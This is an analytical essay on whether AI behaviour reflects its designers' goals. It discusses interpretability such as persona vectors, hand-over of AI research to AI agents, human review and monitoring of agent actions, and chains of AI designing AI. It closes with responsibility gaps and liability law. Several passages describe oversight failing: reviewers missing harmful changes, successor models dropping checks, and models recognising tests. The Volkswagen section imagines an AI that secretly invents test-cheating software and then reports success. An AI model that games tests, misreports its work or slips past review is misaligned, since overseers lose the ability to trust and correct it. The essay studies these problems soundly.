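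Some of what researchers have found looks like beliefs in List's sense. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), who examined how language models represent cities, landmarks, historical figures and news headlines. They found that the models' internal activity encoded where places are and when things happened, even when the prompt was reworded, and that some single neurons reliably tracked location or time. But to show that a model uses a city's stored position to answer a question, researchers have to change that position and see whether the answers change, because being able to read the position from the model doesn't prove that the model uses it.

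Work on "persona vectors", which researchers associated with Anthropic published in 2025, is closer to the designers' concerns because it deals with character traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. The researchers started with a description of a trait. An AI system wrote instructions that encouraged the trait, instructions that discouraged it, and questions to ask under both. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it answered, and subtracted one average from the other:

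persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding this vector to the model's activity made the trait stronger, and subtracting it made the trait weaker. Before the model had written its answer, activity along the vector helped predict how strongly the trait would appear. It also helped predict which training data would encourage the trait. Subtracting the vector from a finished model tended to make the model generally less capable. Adding it during training and no longer adding it afterwards worked better, perhaps because training then didn't have to change the model's weights as much in that direction.

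A designer who had used this method on GPT-4o might have noticed the flattery before users did, but only if she had thought to look for it. Like ordinary tests, the method starts from a trait that somebody has named, so it can miss traits that nobody thought of. The experiments also covered only two fairly small open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and used an AI model to rate how strongly each answer showed a trait. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody listed in advance, but someone still has to recognise which of the millions matter.

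Amodei said in 2025 that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027. Ganguli still writes in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026) that "we hardly understand how it works". He hopes that physics and neuroscience will help explain how large networks learn and compute.

### Testing whether opacity matters

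An experiment could test how much understanding the mechanism helps designers predict a model's behaviour. Researchers would train a set of models, giving half of them a goal that the training record doesn't reveal, and then give all the models to two teams. One team would get the design documents and test results and could run the models as often as it liked. The other would have the same access and could also read and alter the models' internal activity. Both teams would then predict what each model would do in situations the researchers had withheld.

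If the team without internal access predicted just as well, even for models that can recognise a test, opacity would matter much less to the dispute. Kroll would be right that purpose, design and testing are enough, and people could use a system's behaviour alone to argue about whether it carries out its designers' goals. If only the team with internal access predicted well, designers who lack such tools would have little basis for saying that they intended a system's untested behaviour.

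Anthropic's exercise with deliberately flawed models was a step towards this, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find, so the exercise couldn't show how often they would wrongly report a flaw in a sound model. Planted goals may also be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training, where nobody can check the answer.

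## Who decides when AI systems do part of the designing

AI systems now help design other AI systems by choosing settings, writing and grading training examples, and running experiments. If people control a system's behaviour by selecting, tuning and pruning, how much control they have depends on which of these decisions they hand over to AI systems and whether they can check the results.

### Automatic search over settings

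The most limited kind of delegation is letting a program search for good settings. Engineers give it a list of settings, a range for each and a score to maximise. The program trains a model with each of many combinations and keeps the one that scores best. Simple programs try values at random, while others use earlier results to choose what to try next. Some searches also cover parts of the architecture, such as the number of layers.

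People still decide which settings to include, how far each can vary, what to score and how many trials to run. These decisions can settle the outcome in advance. Suppose a program chooses β, the penalty on moving away from the starting model, for the assistant whose raters preferred flattery 60% of the time. The flattering reply has a reward of 0.405 and the frank reply a reward of 0. If the options for β are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the average rewards are 0.24, 0.28 and 0.40, so the program picks 0.1 and the assistant flatters 98% of the time. If the range went down to 0.01, the program would pick that, and the assistant would almost never be frank.

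Suppose the designers also require that the assistant flatter in at most 5% of replies. No value of β meets this limit, because the model starts out flattering in 50% of replies and this reward can only increase that share. The search therefore finds no acceptable value, and the designers learn that they have to change the raters' instructions instead of the setting.

Designers who automate the search therefore lose little control over anything they have put into the score or the limits. But the program compares values only by their scores, while an engineer who tried three values by hand might have read some of the replies and noticed the flattery.

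### AI feedback under written principles

For open questions, somebody or something has to produce the score. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model do much of the scoring. They first had the model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers according to a written principle, and rewrite them, and then trained it to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose which of two replies better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, as they would have on human raters' choices. The model replaced people only in comparing replies for harmlessness, and people still compared them for helpfulness.

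Developers now use models as judges much more widely, as the Olmo team did in its last round of tuning. Anthropic has expanded its principles into a long constitution.

With this method, people write the principles, choose the judging model and the prompts, and decide how much the judge's score counts. The judging model interprets the principles in each case. If a principle requires respect towards the user, the judging model might treat agreement as respect and give flattering answers higher scores, although nobody had asked for flattery.

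A judging model can also be far more consistent than a group of people. If it prefers the flattering reply in 95% of comparisons, where human raters did so in 60%, the reward gap grows from 0.405 to ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94. At β = 1, an assistant that started at 50% would then flatter 95% of the time, whereas the human raters' disagreement had kept it to 60%.

Consistency also helps designers, because they can reword the principle, rerun the same comparisons overnight and see what changed. With human raters, they would have to pay everyone again. So AI feedback makes the designers' choice more explicit and easier to revise, but it also means they see fewer of the cases to which the model applies their principle.

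### Agents that propose and test changes

An agent that can write and run code can also do research on how to train models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. However, developing a new training method differs from reproducing a paper because there is no known right answer.

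In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's research and development its model Claude does. The figures use a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI and explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do, tests a solution and deploys it without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

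Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so people were still closely directing AI in at least 64% of it.

These figures are rough. Anthropic built the prototype index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The index also measures the amount of work, which may have little to do with who makes the important decisions. It would be very high if Claude led all the programming, even if staff kept most of the control by deciding what to reward and what to release, and it would be low if Claude designed the rewards and did nothing else.

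OpenAI described a similar division of labour that month. In *Research acceleration*, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities". The company also kept the power to stop training. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI's post mentioned pausing some training after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement about priorities doesn't promise that people will continue to set them, and the company wants a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

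According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's progress from inside the company and found that human researchers remained in control. Most of the speed-up came from people using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

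Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. His reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

This is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but other people can't check most of it. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

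People still decide when to treat automation as dangerous. A threshold gives them control over this only if they can tell when a model reaches it, and METR and Anthropic may disagree about whether some models already have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

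### The shortage of human attention

People's attention doesn't grow with the number of agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026. The company saw this as a case of Amdahl's law, by which the slow part of a process limits the benefit of speeding up the rest.

Suppose AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half, made up of human review and decisions, unchanged. The whole project then goes

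1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast. The human half used to take 50% of the time and now takes 92%. Anyone who wants to go faster still will look there first.

*Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, in Business Today, describes an Anthropic study in which agents' total working hours overtook those of people in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed themselves were working six times as many hours as the employees. Agents spent about 80% of each session waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval. Some of that waiting may have happened only because the person was away. But an agent that never had to wait would finish in a fifth of the time, which is a strong reason to let agents ask less often.

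### The case that people are not displaced

Styger and colleagues argue that automation doesn't displace people as knowers, and their main example comes from neuroscience. To predict the brain activity of someone looking at a picture, scientists used to pick out features such as brightness and colour themselves. They now get better predictions from the internal activity of a neural network that has processed the same picture, although nobody can easily interpret that activity. The network now seems to select the relevant features in place of the scientists.

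The scientists still choose the pictures, the recording set-up, the network's architecture, its training data and which of its outputs to use. They can also investigate why some of these choices give better predictions than others. There is also new work to do, such as interpreting models and checking them for bias. Styger and colleagues borrow a scheme from the philosopher Luciano Floridi in which one technology acts on another through a third, and people seem to have no part. They argue that somebody designed the technology and is using it. In their view, people can be displaced to different degrees, and how far this goes is "largely a choice".

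The list of human choices is accurate for the research they describe, but an agent working at AL4 could make most of those choices from a single prompt. As agents take over more of the list, the argument depends more and more on its remaining claim, that people decide how much to delegate. That claim would be true even if people delegated everything, so it can't show that they have kept control. Styger and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, saying that having people present isn't enough and that scientists must reflect on their design choices.

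Competition may also limit a company's freedom to decide how much design work to delegate to AI systems. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that if one laboratory paused alone, it would only change who leads. A company that believes this will find it hard to delegate much less than its rivals do.

### Fifty reviews for a thousand changes

A manager who approves a proposal makes only a weak choice if she would have approved it whatever it contained. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a training process, ten of them harmful, and staff have time to review 50. Assume for now that reviewers recognise every harmful change they read.

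If staff pick the 50 at random, each harmful change has a 5% chance of being among them. On average they catch 0.5 harmful changes, and there is a 60% chance they catch none. Finding none is also weak evidence that few changes are harmful. Even if 57 were harmful, a random 50 would include none of them about one time in 20. Random review is good at finding common faults. If 200 changes were harmful, the staff would almost certainly find some and could estimate the total.

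The staff could instead have a model rank the 1,000 changes by risk and read the top 50. If eight of the ten harmful changes are in that group, the staff catch eight. But if the ranking model misses the same problems as the agents that wrote the changes, it may rank all ten as safe, and the staff catch none. They could also read the 40 changes ranked riskiest and 10 picked at random from the other 960.

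| Harmful changes | Caught by random review | Caught by reading the top 50 | Caught by 40 ranked and 10 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, with 8 of them ranked in the top 40 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 10, all ranked as safe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 100, all ranked as safe | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The split loses nothing when the ranking works. If the ranking fails on 100 changes, the ten random reviews have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one of them, which would alert the staff to the problem. The random reviews are unlikely to find a rare fault that the ranking misses.

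In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and software selected about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, to send to people. Anthropic could estimate what the ranking misses by also giving people a small random sample of transcripts.

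Every figure in the table falls if reviewers overlook faults. If they notice only half of the harmful changes they read, they catch half as many. Some faults can't be seen by reading. For example, a new reward may look sensible and show its effects only after training. To find these faults, designers need to run the change and test the resulting model. Automatic tests can cover all 1,000 changes, but they detect only faults that somebody thought to measure.

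Programmers rarely check the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, yet few people would say they have lost control of their programs. They can rely on the compiler because it has to preserve the meaning of their code, and its users have tested that many times. An agent asked to make a model better at research has no such precise meaning to preserve.

Designers can test their review of changes made by AI agents by secretly adding some known to be harmful and counting how many staff approve. If staff reject 18 out of 20, their approval is some evidence that a change is harmless, but if they approve 19, the agents are effectively making the decisions, even though a person signs off every change.

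### A chain of machine designers

Johnson and Verdicchio hold that a machine's goal traces back to a human designer, even when it comes through a series of other machines. This is hard to dispute as a claim about origins, because people built the first system in any such chain and set it to work.

Control depends on how much of what people wanted survives each step. Suppose each generation of AI designs the next, and each time there is a 5% chance of losing some limit that the original designers cared about. If nobody checks, the chance that the limit is still there after ten generations is

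0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If people test every generation and repair 90% of the losses, the risk of losing the limit at each step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that the tenth system still has it rises to 0.995^10, or about 95%. The same people started both chains with the same goal, but in the unchecked chain the tenth system has a 40% chance of lacking the limit.

The calculation assumes that the tests stay equally good throughout. If each generation also tests its successor, a system that has lost the limit may no longer check for it, and later tests would pass every system that lacks it. Greenblatt's condition for trusting such a chain is that each generation can make sure the next one shares its aims, which depends on the quality of the tests. People would have to write and score some tests independently of the systems in the chain, and leave themselves enough time to act on the results.

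## Whose goals they are and who answers for the results

Somebody has to know what a limit was to check whether it has survived ten generations of AI design, which is difficult if the people who shaped the first system never agreed on one. Most of the people who wrote its training text didn't know they were helping to build an assistant. Raters compared replies according to their instructions and their own taste, engineers chose settings, and executives decided what to sell. Companies that deploy the model add standing instructions, and users' thumbs-up ratings may influence the next version. Some people conclude that the resulting behaviour can't reflect any single designer's goal.

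### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computers do. Three were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. The other was the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to an accident, she wrote, its most obvious causes often "do not converge with its locus of decision making".

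Nissenbaum later revisited the barriers with other researchers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The paper explains that she had found many hands at four levels. Nobody in a company makes all the decisions about a program, separate groups of engineers write its parts, the program depends on other programs, and all of them depend on hardware. Machine learning adds more people, because separate groups may handle each stage from gathering data to monitoring the finished model. A bias in the data can grow when a later group selects a model. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, and many people worked on that model too.

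The number of people isn't enough to establish the conclusion, though. Thousands of people build an airliner, and it still does what its manufacturer wants. A better argument is that people who decide separately can produce a combination they would all reject. Suppose three managers vote on three features of an assistant, and each thinks any two would be safe together but all three would be dangerous.

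| Manager | Gives medical advice | Sounds certain | Open to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

The company ends up with an assistant that gives children medical advice in a completely certain tone. Nobody was careless, and training produced exactly what the managers asked for. The GPT-4o update that flattered users came about similarly, from several changes that had each looked beneficial.

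### Whose opinions models express

Opinions are a good place to look for the influence of the many people who shape a model, because training can't aim at a correct answer to a question about abortion or gun control. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of everyone polled and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

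For a question with N answers in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", the score is

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The distance measures how far one set of answers has to shift along the scale to match the other, so "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does. The researchers averaged the score over all the questions. A score of 1 means the model's answers have exactly the same distribution as the group's.

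On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. All the models represented older people, Mormons and widowed people poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought its answers closer to that group's views, but only modestly.

The scores for two OpenAI models show how a tuned model can differ from a base model:

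| Political views of the group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned with human feedback) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

Santurkar and colleagues report a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. In the table, the group the model matches best changes from moderates to liberals after tuning. But the tuned model matches every group, including liberals, less well than the base model does.

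A likely reason is that the tuned model exaggerates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. Suppose 80% of one group approve of a president and 10% of another do. A model that answers "approve" 65% of the time scores 0.85 for similarity to the first group and 0.45 for the second. If tuning raises its figure to 99%, the scores drop to 0.81 and 0.11. The model now gives the first group's majority answer more often, but it resembles that group less because a fifth of its members don't approve.

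It is hard to say whose opinions a model expresses. Santurkar and colleagues write that models don't have opinions of their own and only reflect those of the people involved in their design. But a model could give the same answer almost every time, even when no group of those people agreed that closely. The generally liberal text-davinci-003 also expressed conservative views on religion. This mixture looks more like the result of many people's contributions than of one designer's political programme.

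Santurkar and colleagues didn't establish what opinions the companies wanted their models to express, so the study can't show that the models failed their designers. They also say that an exact match with public opinion may be undesirable. The models are several generations old, and the questions cover only the United States.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the World Values Survey to extend the comparison to other countries, languages and periods. It cites earlier work on Anthropic's Claude, in which translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to the opinions of speakers of those languages. Buyl and colleagues, however, found that the language of a prompt affected how models described politicians. A user's language can therefore change a model's answers without making them representative of that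 language's speakers.

Tuning forces developers to take sides on some questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) selected poll questions that two groups answer differently: 200 that divide people by party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. A developer who trains a model on one group's answers to these questions trains it against the other group's. Training the model to refuse doesn't avoid the choice, since Santurkar and colleagues count a refusal as expressing an opinion.

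### The power to change or withdraw a system

People who think AI systems carry out their designers' goals can accept all this and reply that some contributors have much more power than others. The company that trains and runs a model can release or withdraw it, which raters and people who write web pages can't do. It can also rewrite the raters' instructions, filter the web pages and overrule its own engineers. The three managers would all reject the finished assistant if asked to approve it as a whole.

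A company's goal doesn't have to match the goal of any one employee. A board can adopt a budget that none of its members would have written, and it is still the company's budget. Similarly, an AI system's behaviour may reflect the company's goal even if it doesn't reflect the goal of any single designer.

This is a good reply to the claim that having many contributors makes a shared goal impossible. But the power to withdraw a system affects its behaviour only once somebody notices a problem. It is also crude, because a company that likes nine things about a model and dislikes a tenth may release it anyway, accepting the tenth without wanting it.

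Sometimes no single company has full control over an AI system. A hospital that builds a service on another company's model can stop using the model but may be unable to retrain it. The model's developer can retrain it but may not know what the hospital uses it for. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall other people's copies.

Cooper and colleagues think it is hard to assign blame in such cases, partly because the original developer may not have made clear what the model was for. But they describe tracing the harm as an "addressable technical challenge". Companies could keep records of who chose each dataset, who approved each model and what uses they expected. These records would also show whether anyone had wanted the behaviour that caused the harm.

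### Matthias and the robot dog

Even with perfect records, it might turn out that everyone acted reasonably. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines make this increasingly likely. A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly hold any person responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
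2. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator by explaining what the machine will do. The operator answers for harm if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer does if it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it follows, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for everything it does.

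His best-known example is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. He imagines an advanced version that adjusts its walk to perform better. It learns that galloping saves battery power, runs around the apartment, and injures a small child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

Matthias also describes a lift that learns from traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has to keep learning because a week-long conference on one floor, for example, can change where people want to go. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, and that it would be unjust to blame people for what they couldn't control.

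Matthias's third example is less convincing. A program checks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist, and its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer can't justly be blamed for a false alarm if the program's limitations are clearly known beforehand. But the designers decided how many false alarms to accept, much as the designers of a spam filter decide how much good mail to risk blocking. They had a lot of control over the number of errors, though not over which patients would be affected.

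Matthias's argument also applies better to the lift than to most chat assistants. The lift's program changes after people start using it, whereas an assistant's weights usually stay the same between updates. The assistant's developer can therefore test the weights users will get, though not every conversation.

### How much the makers had to foresee

Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the robot dog's makers gave it the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, so they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. In their view, Matthias can find a responsibility gap only because he has hidden the human decisions behind the accident.

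Johnson and Verdicchio's argument is persuasive about collisions, which any maker of a moving toy should expect. It would be less persuasive if the dog had learned to save power by lying still at the top of the stairs and someone had tripped over it. Johnson and Verdicchio could name a missing instruction for that accident too, but only after hearing about it. If there is always an instruction that would have prevented the harm, its absence can't show that the maker was unreasonable to leave it out.

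Designers can reduce the problem with limits that don't depend on predicting what a machine will learn. A moving robot's energy grows with the square of its speed, so one that learns to move four times as fast can hit a child with 16 times the energy. Its makers can foresee this danger without predicting that the robot will gallop, and a fixed speed limit prevents it however the robot learns to move.

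Popa thinks the gap appears only if people leave human goals out of their account of the machine. She proposes two conditions for judging its behaviour: it should serve the goals people intended for it, and it should respect other background norms and values. A robot dog that runs about may meet the first condition, since its purpose is to entertain a child, but it breaks the norm of safety if it injures the child. In another of Matthias's examples, a Mars rover learns which ground is easy to cross and then falls into a hole. It fails the first condition because it can't explore any further.

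Popa's conditions explain why both outcomes are failures even if the machines did exactly what they had learned to do. The conditions also show who should improve the design. But Popa agrees with Matthias that people don't deserve blame for what they couldn't fully control, and she accepts that designers can't anticipate every consequence. Under her conditions, designers have a duty to prevent the next injury, but whether they deserve blame for the first one still depends on what they could have known.

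*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) questions the assumption that technology creates a special responsibility gap. According to Popa, Tigard holds that both the people who fear the gap and those who hope to close it think technology poses a unique problem for moral and legal practice. Tigard proposes a more dynamic understanding of responsibility that could accommodate harm done by AI. His argument is a useful warning against treating every hard case as a new kind of case, since people have long had to decide who answers for harm that nobody predicted.

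*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) compares using an AI system under human supervision with using an animal as an instrument. An animal can act on its own without being morally responsible, and the person who uses it can still be responsible for the results. A shepherd who sends a dog after sheep doesn't choose its path, but he may be to blame if he sends it across a busy road. The comparison weakens Matthias's third and fourth steps, because it shows that a person can have enough control to be responsible without being able to predict each movement. The comparison is less useful for a machine whose abilities are new, because the shepherd already knows a lot about dogs.

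Involving many people in an AI system may even increase the total responsibility for its results. Kiener (2025) argues that when AI causes harm, many people are responsible rather than too few. If six people each know about a dangerous fault and any one of them could stop the release, each may be fully to blame, because one person's blame doesn't reduce another's. But if each knows only one harmless-looking part of the problem, there may be no one who deserves serious blame, even though each bears some responsibility.

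Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. This is easiest to accept when every option is terrible and someone would otherwise have to live with having chosen. It does not excuse a company that failed to take an available precaution, such as fitting a speed limiter.

### The Volkswagen software

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software to cheat the agency's emissions tests. The software turned the emissions controls on when it detected a test and off in ordinary driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. In this case, people had intended the car to behave differently under test.

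Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, use the Volkswagen fraud to explain what they call triadic agency, which involves a user who wants something, a designer who makes an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact itself. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the work, in this case the company's top managers. The engineers were the designers and the cheating software was the artefact. All three were necessary for the fraud, but only the managers and engineers could have intentions, so only they could be responsible.

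The managers said the engineers had decided to cheat on their own, because they couldn't meet the emissions standards without more investment and were afraid to admit it. Even if this is true, the managers helped cause the cheating, perhaps without intending it, by demanding both the performance and the test result and by creating a company in which engineers feared reporting failure.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces the engineers with an advanced AI. The managers tell the AI to make the car pass the test without making the car more expensive. It reports success, and the EPA later finds that the AI has invented much the same cheating software. The AI is now the designer, but Johnson and Verdicchio hold that it only causes things and has no intentions, so it can't be malicious or negligent.

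Who is responsible for what depends on how people made the AI. The managers may have asked for a system that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. Or they may have asked for a law-abiding system, and the engineers ignored them. Or the engineers may have failed to ask whether the system would work on anything that the law regulates. Even if machines had designed the AI, the people who first delegated the goal might be negligent for not setting adequate limits.

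The software can be identical in both versions of the story. In the first, people wanted a car that cheated, while in the second they may have wanted one that didn't but written an instruction that a cheating car satisfied, which is specification gaming. Investigators couldn't tell which had happened by reading the software, so they would have to find out what people asked for and what they knew.

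Johnson and Verdicchio reserve responsibility for people because they see it as a way of motivating people to behave well, so it belongs with those who can make harm less likely. This is a good reason to make the managers answer for the AI's cheating, but it concerns future behaviour and is not evidence that the managers wanted their car to cheat.

### How California and the EU assign liability

A company may be legally liable, meaning it has to pay for harm, without being morally to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability.

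California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, limits the defences available to people sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. Defendants who developed, modified or used the system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Defendants can still blame one another. AB 316 lets them present other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far somebody else was at fault. If the robot dog injured a child in California, its maker couldn't argue that the dog had acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable maker would have foreseen the accident. Much of Matthias's point about foresight therefore still applies under AB 316.

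The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

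When a court judges whether a product is defective, the directive requires it to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at the time of sale, but not if the defect comes from software still under its control. The maker of the dog would have trouble avoiding liability by arguing that the dog learned to gallop after it was sold.

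The directive also makes opacity less of an obstacle for the injured person. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if the person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

The directive addresses the problem of many hands by letting an injured person claim the full amount from any one of the companies liable for the same damage. If the dog's manufacturer and the supplier of its defective software are both liable for €10,000, the parents can collect all of it from the manufacturer, and the two companies can argue about their shares afterwards. Nobody has to decide whose goals the dog's behaviour reflected before the parents are paid. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

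The directive leaves several gaps. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss, so the executive stuck on the 34th floor would have to rely on some other law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

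Companies may also have to explain their conduct when nobody is claiming money. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an oversight committee or a journalist. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain its conduct, and the forum can question it, judge it and possibly impose consequences. OpenAI's published account of the break-in at Hugging Face explained the company's part in an attack it hadn't wanted. But a voluntary report isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires someone with the power to ask further questions.

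### Causing, intending, foreseeing and paying

A company can foresee an outcome and help cause it without intending or wanting it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a program that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it examines 10,000 images, its developers should expect about 600 mistakes, though they can't say which patients will be misdiagnosed.

Matthias argues that statistics of this kind don't settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid any particular error. But developers who expect 600 mistakes can warn doctors, arrange second opinions or decide not to sell the program. They know enough to be responsible for those decisions. Cooper and colleagues also warn that developers can use statistics to avoid blame, by saying that mistakes within the 6% were expected and blaming any others on a "bug".

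| Case | Did people's choices help cause it? | Did they intend it? | Could they have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's engineers write cheating software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI writes it after managers ask only for a pass | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, as a possible shortcut |
| The robot dog injures a child | Yes | No | The collision, but perhaps not the galloping |
| The cancer program misreads an image | Yes | No | The number of mistakes, but not the patient |

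People's choices helped cause the harm in every row, so tracing the harm to those choices doesn't show what people intended. Liability doesn't show intent either. Under the European directive, the maker of the robot dog could have to pay even if it had tested the dog carefully and would have been horrified by the accident. AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but that doesn't show that the argument is false.

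An AI system's behaviour can also be entirely a company's doing without making the company liable. For example, a company might deliberately build an assistant that flatters its users and owe them nothing, because flattery seldom causes the kinds of damage for which courts award money.

Liability can still bring a machine's behaviour closer to what its designers would want. Suppose a company sells 10,000 robot dogs, one in 100 injures somebody, and each injury costs €5,000. If the company is liable, it can expect to pay €500,000. Fitting every dog with a €20 speed limiter would cost €200,000, which is worthwhile if it prevents more than 40% of the injuries. The company can work this out from an estimate of how often the dogs will injure people, even if it doesn't foresee specific behaviours such as a dog learning to gallop.
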